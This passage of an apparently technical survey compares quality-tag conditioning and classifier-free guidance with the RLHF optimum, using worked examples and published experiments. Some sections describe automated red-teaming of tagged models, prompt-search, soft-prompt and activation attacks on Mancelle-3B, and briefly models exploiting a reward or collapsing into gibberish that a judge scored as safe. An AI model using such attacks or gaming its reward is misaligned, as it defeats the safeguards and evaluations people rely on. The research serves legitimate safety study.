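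Guidance helps when β is small, because exponential tags then become rare. A tag built for β = 5 marks 75% of the three-answer corpus, and guidance with w = 10 then gives β = 0.5. A tag built directly for β = 0.5 would mark only 15% of the corpus. But guidance also multiplies the network's errors. If the network's estimate of a text's log ratio is off by 0.1, the text's odds are off by 11% at w = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 at w = 10.

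*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) applies the same algebra to several models, each already trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward. If each model has reached its own π*, the logarithm of its probability ratio to the reference model is its reward divided by β, minus a constant. Multiplying that logarithm by γ replaces β with β/γ, and adding the logarithms for several models gives the optimum for the sum of their rewards. Developers could likewise give a "helpful" tag and a "harmless" tag separate weights.

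The nominal weight γ may not give the intended β. Hamidieh and colleagues used some training recipes that discard the reward's scale, and ratios from different models partly cancel when averaged. At γ = 1, the combined model then stayed closer to the reference model than a directly trained model did, so they also tested a larger γ, which they chose based on the measured size of the ratios.

### Tags for which the weight should not matter

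An ideal threshold tag has a likelihood of 0 or 1, and raising either value to a positive power w leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues used a threshold tag that marked actions at least as good as the agent's average. They noted that w should have no effect in theory, but they got better results by varying it.

One possible reason is that trained networks blur the cutoff. If a network's predictions imply that p(good | x) is 0.9 for one text and 0.6 for another, conditioning raises the first text's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.5 at w = 1 and 3.4 at w = 3. Labelling errors have a similar effect. If labellers tag 90% of right texts and 5% of wrong ones as good, conditioning on the tag multiplies the odds of a right text by 18 at w = 1 and by 324 at w = 2. If half of the prior's texts are right, the share of right texts becomes 94.7% at w = 1 and 99.7% at w = 2.

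Changing w changes the distribution that a logistic tag produces, but no weight makes it match π* exactly, because w multiplies the tag's log-likelihood by the same factor everywhere and leaves it a nonlinear function of the reward. With t = τ = 1, the three answers have probabilities 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19 at w = 1, and 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31 at w = 2. The second set is much closer to π* at β = 1, though B is still too common.

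### Guidance is not temperature

Users can also sharpen a model's output by lowering its sampling temperature T. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. To compare this with guidance, suppose the sampler could do it for whole texts. At T = 1/2, the tagged model's distribution becomes

p(x | good)² ∝ π₀(x)² · p(good | x)²

This squares the prior as well as the likelihood. For the exponential tag with β = 1:

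| Sampling method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged model | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Guidance, w = 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

At a temperature of zero, the tagged model would always produce B, its most probable answer, while increasing w without limit would lead it to always produce C, the answer with the highest reward. Temperature also changes the relative probabilities of equally good answers. If the prior favours one of them 2 to 1, a temperature of 1/2 makes the ratio 4 to 1, while guidance leaves it at 2 to 1, as π* does.

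The two settings can be combined, and experiments on image generation show how much their effects differ. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, studied three models that produce images token by token from a written description. Their formula has a guidance strength λ, which equals w − 1, and a separate temperature. At temperature zero, the models produced almost uniform blocks of colour without guidance and images of the described objects with it. When the sampler used only the difference between the predictions with and without the description, the images had too much texture.

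The cause was a tendency to repeat earlier tokens, which was strong in both predictions. Sampling only the most probable token led to repetition, while guidance gave more weight to what the description added. Zhou and colleagues traced the tendency to large plain areas in the training images, and proved for a small network that the tendency can persist even after successful training. Since this explanation depends on a property of images, it gives little reason to expect the same benefit for text.

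The effect of a larger w depends on the condition. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) applies the formula to control policies, with the agent's current situation as the condition and its general action habits as the prior. A larger w then ties the action more closely to the situation, which is not equivalent to a smaller β because the situation is not a measure of quality.

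### Asking for one reward value

Increasing w can be counterproductive when the user requests a particular reward y. With the bell-shaped likelihood of width σ that Zhou and Levine use for such requests, guidance targets

π₀(x) · exp( −w · (y − r(x))² / 2σ² )

The bell curve's width becomes σ/√w, so a larger weight penalises texts more heavily for any departure from y, even when their reward is higher. In the earlier example, where the requested reward is 1, raising w from 1 to 4 lowers C's probability from 8% to 3% and raises the probability of B, which matches the request, from 41% to 76%.

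With normally distributed rewards, a request for y = 2 and σ = 1 gives an average reward of 1 at w = 1 and 1.6 at w = 4. The average never passes 2, however large w is. The standard deviation also falls from 0.71 to 0.45, whereas under π* it stays at 1. When both averages are 1.6, 34% of texts from π* have rewards above 2, compared with 19% of guided texts.

A very high request avoids the penalty in theory. Choosing w = σ²/(β·y) makes the likelihood proportional to

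exp( r/β ) · exp( −r² / (2β·y) )

and the second factor approaches 1 as y grows. But the network has seen few or no examples with such labels, and Zhou and Levine warn that requests outside the training data can produce bad actions.

### Contrasting two requests

Their remedy is to compare a high request y₊ with a lower one y₋:

π₀(x) · [ p(x | y₊) / p(x | y₋) ]^w

Both likelihoods contain the factor exp(−r²/2σ²), so it cancels in the ratio. What remains is

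π₀(x) · exp( w · (y₊ − y₋) · r(x) / σ² )

which is π* with β = σ² / ( w · (y₊ − y₋) ). In the three-answer example with σ = 1, contrasting requests for 2 and 1 at w = 1 gives exactly 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

The cancellation works for any label whose probability has the form

p(y | r) = h(y) · exp( T(y) · r − F(r) )

Statisticians call this an exponential family. Here h and T depend only on the label, and F depends only on the reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the likelihoods of two labels removes F, and the two values of h contribute only a constant. The contrast therefore gives π* when

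1/β = w · [ T(y₊) − T(y₋) ]

For the bell curve, T(y) = y/σ². If the labels were noisier for good texts than for bad ones, the bell curve would no longer have this form and the quadratic terms would not cancel.

With the bell curve, only the difference between the two requests matters, so neither has to be extreme. If rewards are normally distributed and σ = 1, contrasting 0.5 with −0.5 at w = 2 gives β = 0.5 and an average reward of 2. This avoids making a rare request, but the network must then estimate the ratio accurately for texts with rewards near 2, which is a difficult extrapolation because those texts rarely carry either label.

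The formula also requires the labels to be somewhat random, so Zhou and Levine add noise to them. Without it, no text could have both y₊ and y₋ as possible labels, and the ratio would be zero, infinite or undefined. They report that noiseless labels still worked well in their experiments, presumably because the network generalises between neighbouring values.

### Contrasting good with bad

A logistic tag is an exponential family with only two labels. Its likelihood ratio is

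p(good | x) / p(bad | x) = exp( (r(x) − t) / τ )

so that

π₀(x) · [ p(x | good) / p(x | bad) ]^w

equals π* with β = τ/w. The threshold t cancels. With t = τ = 1, the good tag alone gave the three answers 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19, but contrasting it with the bad tag at w = 1 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Earlier, reaching those figures with a logistic tag meant raising the threshold until only 1.4% of the corpus qualified. Here 38% gets the good tag.

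The contrast gives up the protection that Wang and colleagues saw in a logistic tag. It again favours an answer with a 99.9% chance of the good tag over one with a 99% chance by a factor of 10. That factor is also hard to learn, because it depends on bad tags that appear only once in 1,000 answers in the first case and once in 100 in the second. The contrast is appropriate when developers trust the highest rewards and have enough data to distinguish them.

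Some image systems use a description of a poor image in place of the unconditional prediction. For quality tags, this gives

p(x | bad)^(1−w) · p(x | good)^w

Guidance that contrasts the good tag with the bad tag, with weight w, starts from the distribution of bad text instead of the prior. With a logistic tag, its effective β ranges from τ/w for texts that rarely get the good tag to τ/(w − 1) for texts that nearly always get it. At w = 2, the three answers have probabilities 0.15, 0.37 and 0.49. When w is large, the tilt is close to exponential, but the resulting distribution never exactly matches the RLHF target π*.

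None of these contrasts is well defined for a perfect threshold tag, because no text could receive both tags. A trained network will still output small probabilities where the true probabilities are zero, so a ratio that divides by them reflects the network's errors.

### Why guiding each token misses the target

A language model cannot score all possible texts before generating its first token, so the sampler combines the two predictions for the next token, rescales the result to sum to one, draws a token and repeats. Under plain conditioning, this gives whole texts the intended probabilities, because the product of the conditional token probabilities is the conditional probability of the whole text. When w > 1, sampling this way does not give the same distribution as applying guidance to whole texts.

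Let a be a possible first token. The whole-text target gives it a weight of

π₀(a) · E[ p(good | x)^w | a ]

where the average covers the prior's texts that start with a. Token-by-token guidance instead uses

π₀(a) · p(good | a)^w = π₀(a) · ( E[ p(good | x) | a ] )^w

The first expression averages the powers, while the second raises the average to a power. They agree when w = 1 or when every text that starts with the prefix a has the same chance of being good.

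Suppose the prior starts texts with U or V equally often. Every text that starts with U gets the good tag with probability 0.5. Half of the texts that start with V never get the tag, and the other half always do. At w = 2, the correct weights are 0.5² = 0.25 for U and (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5 for V, so V should be twice as likely as U. Token-by-token guidance gives both a weight of 0.5², so they remain equally likely. The gap widens as w increases. At w = 5, V should be 16 times as likely as U, but token-by-token guidance still makes them equally likely.

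V should have the higher probability because the model can still choose among its continuations. After V, it can always write a good text, but after U, its chance of doing so is at most even. Token-by-token guidance doesn't account for this later choice.

Guiding each step can also make w matter when it should not. In the earlier two-sentence example, a document tag favours the opening S over T by 9 to 1. Because the tag is a perfect threshold, guiding the whole text would leave S at 90% for any positive w. Guiding each step with w = 2 squares the odds to 81 to 1, which raises S to 98.8%.

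The contrastive method has this problem even at w = 1. Suppose texts after V have either a 10% or a 90% chance of getting the good tag, while texts after U always have a 50% chance. The good-to-bad ratio is 1 after U and averages 4.6 after V, so texts from the exact target start with V 82% of the time. But after one token, the average chance of a good tag is 50% for both openings, so the token-by-token contrast weights them equally.

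### What the sampler leaves out

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) identifies the same error in temperature sampling, where people often assume that lowering the temperature at each token sharpens the distribution over whole texts. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers made from a and b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, and after b, both tokens are equally likely. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of complete answers gives a 21% chance that an answer starts with b, while sampling each token at a temperature of 1/2 gives a 31% chance.

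*Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to rescaling at every token instead of once at the end. This also explains the example with U and V. At w = 2, the total weight of the second token before rescaling is 1 after U and 2 after V. Rescaling removes this factor of 2, which should favor V.

*Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) omits these rescaling factors when deriving a whole-image formula from token-by-token guidance, so its derivation does not hold in general. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token sampler is an approximation. It would be exact if the factors did not depend on the tokens already chosen.

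Diffusion models have a related problem because they apply guidance to partly noisy data at every step. *Cola2* (2026) points out that tilting the distribution correctly at each noise level does not guarantee the right final distribution. Zhou and Levine's proof likewise covers only finished actions, and they describe its use at intermediate steps as an approximation.

Samplers can correct token-by-token guidance by keeping the rescaling factors as weights. In the example, about 50 of 100 drafts would start with each letter. Giving those that start with V twice the weight restores the odds of 1 to 2. Loula and colleagues explain that if the sampler waits until every draft is complete to apply the weights, it spends most of its computation on drafts that end up with little weight. Resampling during generation moves that computation to more promising drafts.

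Better sampling does not always noticeably improve the result. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) applied a sampling correction to a method that multiplies several predictions of an answer together. The correction mostly changed the wording and had little effect on task performance. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that samplers designed to sharpen whole texts still miss their target with realistic amounts of computation.

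Exponential tags at w = 1 and graded tags drawn at random avoid the problem because both generate text by plain conditioning, which keeps the token probabilities consistent with the whole-text target.

### Predicting quality from an unfinished text

The difficulty remains when a separate reward model replaces the tag. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that calculating π*'s exact next-token probabilities requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to generate, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations.

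Rashid and colleagues also prove that a reward model trained only on complete texts can give unfinished ones arbitrary scores. It might score every unfinished answer as zero and assign the whole reward at the last token, in which case guidance would leave all the earlier token choices unchanged. They therefore train their reward model on partial texts. Even so, the resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two RLHF optima, one for texts of the current length and one for texts one token shorter, so they do not come from a single π*.

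A separate classifier has the same task. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) notes that a classifier used at each token must predict a property of the complete output from its beginning. A tagged model learns this automatically. For a prefix s and a next token v, Bayes' rule gives

p(v | s, good) / p(v | s) = p(good | s, v) / p(good | s)

so the model's two predictions imply how much v changes the chance that the finished text will be good.

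This ratio cannot exceed 1/p(good | s), because no probability exceeds one. Errors in the network can push it above that limit, especially for rare tokens. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of one in 100 million without the tag and one in a million with it. At w = 3, the guidance formula gives the token a weight of 0.01, even though the tagged model would almost never choose it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) excludes tokens that are too improbable under the ordinary prompt to prevent this. The exclusion departs from the guidance formula but worked well in the paper's tests.

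### Likelihood ratios as a measure of value

Contrasting good with bad at a single token has a similarly direct meaning. As Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*,

ln[ p(v | s, good) / p(v | s, bad) ] = logit p(good | s, v) − logit p(good | s)

where logit p = ln( p/(1 − p) ). The ratio therefore ranks next tokens by their chance of leading to a good text. This holds only if both predictions are conditionals of the same joint distribution of texts and tags. Conditional training on one corpus aims at exactly that, but simply prompting a model with helpful and misleading advice does not.

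Nguyen and colleagues tested the second case on AIME 2025 mathematics problems. They scored a model's solutions by how much more probable each token became after a helpful explanation than after a plausible but wrong one. Correct solutions outscored incorrect ones only 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. For another model answering biology questions, where the extra information was the correct answer, correct responses outscored incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time. Developers could run the same check on a tagged model before relying on its ratios.

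A ratio can rank tokens perfectly and still be the wrong size. Suppose one next token leads to a right answer 99% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, and the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For any β, π* multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by less than 1.98, the ratio of their success rates. Contrasting good with bad at that token, with w = 1, multiplies those odds by 99.

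## Experiments with tagged language models

Later work on quality tags builds largely on pretraining experiments that Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. Tags removed most of the unwanted text from a small model's output. Korbak and colleagues did not measure how close the tagged model came to π*. They tested only one method that aims directly at π*, and they ran it at a very weak setting.

### The 2023 pretraining experiments

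Every model had 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the most efficient amount for a model of that size. The text was either 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages and other writing, or 1.5 million Python files. Each task had its own reward and threshold:

| Task | Reward of a sentence or line | Condition for the good tag |
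|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Minus the classifier's probability that it is toxic | Probability of at most 0.00056 |
| Personal information | Minus the number of detected items per character | No detected items |
| Python style | Minus the number of style errors per character | No style errors |

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with conditional training and four other methods. Filtering drops documents with a low average reward. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-reward segments. Reward-weighted regression gives higher-reward segments more weight in training, and advantage-weighted regression bases the weight on the reward minus a prediction of that reward.

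They then drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them. The average toxicity was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, a reduction by a factor of about 13. The tagged model's score was still falling when training ended. No other method scored better than tagging on any task, except filtering on Python style. The classifier that scored the samples for toxicity had also assigned the tags, so some of the improvement could come from text that it wrongly labels harmless.

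They measured general ability by estimating KL(GPT-3, model), using a 12-billion-parameter code model in place of GPT-3 for Python. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between this divergence and the toxicity score. They tried several thresholds and chose among them by the same two measures, not by trying to match a particular β.

Korbak later said in an online discussion that they had given the good tag to only about the safest 5% of sentences. This fits the strict toxicity threshold but is hard to reconcile with the other two tasks, where every sentence without detected personal information and every line without a style error got the good tag. These probably made up far more than 5% of the sentences and lines. In those two tasks the threshold was also the highest possible reward, so for a single segment the tag's target is exactly the limit of π* as β → 0.

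If 95% of sentences have the bad tag, prompting with it should give nearly ordinary text, because by Bayes' rule no sentence can become more than 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as under the prior. Korbak reported that the models did tend to write toxic text after the bad tag, but that the tag did not always mean bad text.

Leaving a random 1% of sentences untagged brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 and barely affected its toxicity. Korbak and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's untagged samples are out of distribution for a model trained only on tagged text.

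Tagging did little harm to performance on most tests of ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the tagged toxicity model averaged 71.4 after further training, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model. For personal information, the tagged model averaged 72.5 and the ordinary model 72.1. The exception was HumanEval, which asks models to write working programs. The tagged model did no better there than filtering or either weighted regression, and only filtering matched the ordinary model when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Tagged models also used a less varied vocabulary across samples, though they did not repeat themselves much more within a sample.

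Introducing tags late worked less well. For personal information, a model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Adding tags for the second half of training gave 0.0018, and a shorter period of tagged fine-tuning gave 0.0023. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 by putting control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

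### The comparison with exponential weighting

Reward-weighted regression multiplies the training loss on each segment by exp(r/β). With one reward per text, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this produces π*. Filtering truncates the prior, much as a threshold tag on whole documents does. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both methods for answers to prompts, either training only on answers whose reward exceeds t or weighting every answer by exp(r/β).

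In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, reward-weighted regression improved the scores only slightly and reduced the models' general ability. But the settings made the tilt so weak that these results are little evidence that a hard threshold is a better target than an exponential tilt.

For toxicity, they used β = 1. The reward lies between −1 and 0, so π* can change the odds between two texts by a factor of at most e, or 2.72. If the prior's average toxicity is 0.0141, the average under π* is lowest when every text scores exactly 0 or 1. It is then

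(0.0141 / e) / ( 1 − 0.0141 · (1 − 1/e) ) ≈ 0.0052

Even a perfect model of π* would therefore be nearly five times as toxic as the tagged model. If the toxic texts all scored 0.5 instead of 1, the average would be 0.0086. The average would fall to the tagged model's 0.0011 only if β were about 0.39 or lower.

This estimate is not in the paper and is only a rough guide to the actual run. The figure 0.0141 comes from samples drawn at temperature 0.7, with the least likely tokens excluded, so it is not the true average under the prior. Training also weighted each sentence separately, while the evaluation scored whole samples. In a sample with several toxic sentences, the weights multiply and the tilt can exceed a factor of e.

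The tilt was even weaker in the other two tasks, which used β = 10. A 100-character sentence with one email address has a reward of −0.01, so its weight is exp(−0.001), or 0.999, compared with 1 for a clean sentence. Training with these weights is practically the same as ordinary training. Halving that sentence's weight would take a β of about 0.014.

Large batches probably also contributed to the loss of general ability. In the toxicity task, reward-weighted regression averaged only 58.2 on GLUE, but its batches were 16 times as large as those of ordinary or conditional training, so the network received one sixteenth as many updates from the same number of training tokens. In the personal information task, where the batch sizes were equal, it averaged 70.1 against the ordinary model's 72.1, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

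A fairer comparison would give both methods the same average toxicity, but their targets could still be far apart. Suppose the prior has an average toxicity of 0.0141, each text has one tag, and the safest 5% of texts get the good tag. At β = 0.39, KL(tagged, π*) is between 2.96 and 3.00 nats. The prior is much closer to π*, with KL(π₀, π*) below 0.04 nats.

The reason is that toxic text is rare, so removing it requires only a small change to the prior, whereas a 5% tag also removes most of the harmless text. If 1.41% of texts scored 1 and the rest scored 0, tagging all the harmless texts as good would leave a divergence from π* of only 0.001 nats. A strict threshold may still help a small network learn the difference between the tags, but excluding so much acceptable text could partly explain the tagged models' less varied vocabulary.

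### Training toward the posterior without tags

Pandey and colleagues' method, BRAIN, trains a model directly toward the posterior, using weighted samples instead of tags. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. For each prompt, BRAIN draws 32 answers and compares each answer's share under the target with its share under the current model. Training then makes answers more likely if the model produces them too rarely and less likely if it produces them too often.

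Their comparison includes two versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one trained on the original human comparisons and one on the model's own answers as ranked by the reward model. It also includes the rejection-sampling method of Liu and colleagues. The table gives the share of test prompts on which each method beat the dataset's reference answer:

| Method | Dialogue, training reward | Dialogue, separate judge | Summaries, training reward | Summaries, separate judge |
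|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, human comparisons | 54.6% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DPO, model's own answers | 87.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 60.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 84.6% | 67.2% | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| BRAIN | 95.4% | 74.4% | 95.2% | 64.7% |

All four methods start from the same formula for π*, yet their results differ widely. In dialogue, switching DPO to the model's own answers raised its win rate on the training reward by 33 points without improving it on the separate judge. Pandey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model exploited the reward. When they changed BRAIN so that it no longer subtracted the current model's share, its win rate on the training reward fell from 95% to 58% in dialogue and 61% in summaries. The target stayed the same, so the whole difference came from how well training approached it.

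They also plotted average reward against KL divergence from the starting model. At the same divergence, BRAIN had a higher average reward than DPO trained on the model's own answers. No distribution can have a higher average reward than π* at a given divergence, so the DPO models did not match π* for any β. BRAIN's models may have fallen short too, but the plot cannot show by how much.

The effective β in these experiments may be much smaller than the nominal one. Pandey and colleagues set γ, which plays the role of β, to 1, but they averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer instead of summing them. If they did so throughout the loss, the average log ratio per token at the target rises by 1 for each point of reward. For answers of 100 tokens, the total log ratio then rises by 100 per point, which corresponds to β = 0.01.

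These experiments include neither a tagged model nor standard RLHF with PPO. Quark does compare tags with PPO, as described earlier, but it too reports only rewards, fluency and variety.

### Tags when the context pulls the other way

Korbak and colleagues tested whether a tag still works when the rest of the prompt tends to elicit bad text. They used automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another produce such text. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote new prompts modelled on the most successful earlier ones. The tagged models' scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models, but rose with every round.

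Results for the single most effective prompts were more mixed. For toxicity, the worst prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, the tagged model had the higher worst score, 0.058 compared with 0.036, in response to a list of invented email addresses.

The position of the tag may have contributed. The good tag came before the hostile prompt. In training, a good tag never came directly before a sentence with an email address, so this combination had a probability of zero. Bayes' rule does not define what should follow in that case, and the network had to extrapolate. Putting a good tag between the prompt and the response would make the condition well defined.

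Hostile prompts are an extreme case of the hard prompts discussed earlier, where a threshold tag's target contains only acceptable text but π* does not. If a hostile prompt makes 99% of the prior's continuations toxic, each with a toxicity score of 1, and the rest score 0, then 97% of continuations are still toxic under π* at β = 1, and 40% at β = 0.2. So a tagged model that still produces acceptable text under a hostile prompt may be a worse copy of RLHF's target than one that produces toxic text.

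Castillo and colleagues designed their model, Mancelle-3B, to keep following its controls under such pressure. They argue that an ordinary model has to infer what kind of text it is writing from the context, so whoever writes the context controls the inference. In Mancelle, a separate part of the network reads the features that describe the next segment, and the part that writes text can read that part's output but cannot change it.

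They also cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined each opening to a continuation from elsewhere. This makes the context less useful for predicting what comes next, so the model has to rely more on the features. They pretrained the model on 54 billion tokens, repeated nearly ten times, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations and on 361,000 conversations with answers written around a chosen concept.

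For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, on the same kind of conversations, with the concept in its prompt. One version received a plain instruction. The other received a list of features with levels, in the style of SteerLM, a 2023 method that conditions a model on graded attributes. Attackers then added text to the user's request to suppress the concept:

| Model and control | Concept score kept after a prompt search | Concepts broken by a trained attacker | Concept score kept after soft prompts |
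|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, vector fitted to examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Mancelle, one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, instruction in prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, feature list in prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Fine-tuning alone protected Pythia fairly well against the prompt search. Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger model with an ordinary instruction and no such fine-tuning, kept only 26% of its score. Mancelle's advantage was much larger against the trained attacker and against soft prompts, which are artificial inputs that an attacker with full access to the network optimises instead of writing words.

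In a smaller experiment that controlled more closely for differences in training, Castillo and colleagues compared a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data. After the attacks, the concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for Mancelle and at most 0.83 for the ordinary model. This is good evidence for the design as a whole, but the ordinary model lacked both the features in pretraining and the separate channel, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

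Attackers who could write directly into Mancelle's internal activations weakened its controls about as much as they weakened those of other models. Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower benchmark results to the repeated training data.

The spliced documents also change the prior. Suppose a continuation has a probability of one in a million after a given context, but one in a thousand across the whole corpus. If 15% of continuations come from elsewhere in the corpus, its probability after that context rises to about 0.00015, or 150 times the original. This makes it easier for a control to override the context, but the model then conditions a different distribution from the one that RLHF on natural text would start with.

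### Tags that the model predicts

A model's prediction of a tag can also serve as a warning about its own text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They inserted a special token at each position in harmful documents with 5% probability. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam writes several drafts in parallel and drops those in which the special token is likely to come next.

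If the model has learned this scheme perfectly and no warning has yet appeared, the probability of the special token is 0.05 times the probability that the document is harmful. A predicted probability of 1% therefore means a 20% chance that the document is harmful. With enough drafts, weighting each one by its probability of being harmless would reproduce the prior conditioned on harmless text. SafeBeam instead searches for highly probable text and applies a cutoff, so its output is not a sample from that distribution.

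Sam and colleagues also rewrote harmful documents with added context and turned the worst ones into examples of refusal. They introduced all these changes at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Without the changes, the model trained only on safe text. SafeBeam worked best when the changes were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, introducing them after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest base models, and training only on safe text gave the least safe.

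The SafeBeam finding agrees with the earlier result that tags work better when they are present throughout training. The result for safe-only text contrasts with the 2023 experiments, where filtering performed strongly. This newer result supports keeping bad text in the corpus with a label, though the refusals and added context may account for much of the benefit.

A control token can also work without being a quality tag in the Bayesian sense. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left a finished chatbot unchanged and trained only a few artificial tokens that make it refuse requests about topics such as alcohol or gambling. On other requests, a KL penalty kept the answers close to the original ones. With five tokens per topic and four topics active, an 8-billion-parameter model refused all the targeted requests and 1.8% of the others. With written instructions instead, it refused 44.5%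 of the targeted requests and 13.9% of the others. But the tokens were trained to produce a fixed refusal, so they do not select from the answers the model would otherwise have given in proportion to their prior probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a reward in pretraining without tags. They continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which wrote the next 128 tokens of a document, and another model judged the result. They trained mainly with online DPO, which raises the probability of the best candidate continuation and lowers that of the worst.

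For safety, they used documents with unsafe openings. The candidates could include the model's own continuations, the original text and a safer rewrite of it. Quality here is the percentage of comparisons won against the original model, and safety is an average over five tests:

| Training method | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
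| Imitate one of its own continuations, without judging | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Imitate the rewrite | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Imitate the better of the rewrite and its own continuation | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
| Online DPO on the same two candidates | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| Online DPO on the original and 16 continuations | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

A good safety score is weak evidence that a model is close to π*, as the second row shows. The model in that row had collapsed into producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which the judge rated as safe. π* would give such text almost no probability, because the prior gives it almost none.

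The fourth and fifth rows compare two ways of learning from the same kinds of candidates. Imitating the better candidate made the model safer, but online DPO improved its writing far more, especially after unsafe openings. This suggests that learning explicitly from the worse candidate, as DPO does, can help. A tagged model is also trained on bad text, but prompting it with only the good tag uses the contrast between good and bad text less directly than guidance with both tags would.

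The method also trains on the difficult case in which an unsafe opening should lead to a safe continuation. Such pairs may be uncommon in a natural corpus, in which case a tagged model would train on few of them. On unsafe documents, the share of safe continuations rose from 68.0% to 93.4%. Tan and colleagues suggest adding control tokens so that users could still request unsafe text where it is appropriate, such as a villain's lines in a film script. Adding them would also allow a direct comparison of tags with reinforcement learning, using the same documents and judge.

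### How to measure the gap directly

None of these experiments measured the divergence between a tagged model and π*. Measuring it would be fairly easy for a small model on the toxicity task, because the highest possible reward is known and most text is harmless.

Researchers would first train an ordinary model to use as the prior π₀. They would then sample a corpus from it, score every text with the classifier and train a second model on the tagged texts, so that both targets have the same prior.

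Drawing exact samples from π* also takes little compute. If s(x) is the toxicity of a text, rejection sampling keeps each text from the prior with probability exp(−s(x)/β). When average toxicity is 0.0141, the share kept is at least exp(−0.0141/β) by Jensen's inequality, or 96% at β = 0.39 and 87% at β = 0.1. This share is also an estimate of Z.

Both models can report the exact log-probability of any text. The divergence of the tagged model from the target is therefore

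KL(tagged, π*) = E[ ln p(x | good) − ln π₀(x) + s(x)/β ] + ln Z

where the average is over texts from the tagged model. The samples have to come from its unmodified distribution, at a temperature of 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. If the quantity in brackets has a standard deviation of 1 nat, 10,000 samples give the average to within about 0.01 nats.

The experiment should include at least two kinds of tag. For a tag on the safest 5% of texts, the theory predicts a divergence of about 3 nats at β = 0.39. For an exponential tag, it predicts zero, so any measured divergence would come from imperfect learning. The same formula works for a model trained by reward-weighted regression or by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues tried the latter as a fine-tuning method but left it out because its results were not competitive.

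Rejection sampling becomes impractical when high rewards are rare, but the parallel sampling method of Hwang and colleagues could then approximate π*. It could weight unfinished texts by the chance of a good tag implied by a model trained with an exponential tag. Errors in these estimates would make the sampling less efficient, but the method would still converge to π* as the number of samples grows if it weighted the finished texts by their actual rewards.

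## Experiments in simulated control

In simulated control tasks, researchers can check whether a policy's actions have the quality requested, which is hard to do with text. They can train a value function to estimate how good any action is in any situation, request a certain quality from the policy, and use the value function to judge whether the resulting action has that quality.

In these tasks, a simulated robot observes its situation (the state) and chooses an action, such as a small arm movement. The behaviour that generated the recorded data serves as the prior. Quality is usually measured by the advantage, which is how much more total reward an action is expected to bring than the average for its state. Since that average is the same for every action in a state, tilting the prior by exp(advantage/β) gives the same distribution as tilting it by expected total reward. This distribution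 is the KL-regularized optimum for a single decision, with later behaviour held fixed.

### A threshold on advantage

Frans and colleagues tagged every action with an estimated advantage of at least zero, and then applied guidance. They tested this on nine tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated mazes, ball games and object manipulation, and on eight robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. All the methods they compared used the same value function and differed only in how they turned it into a policy.

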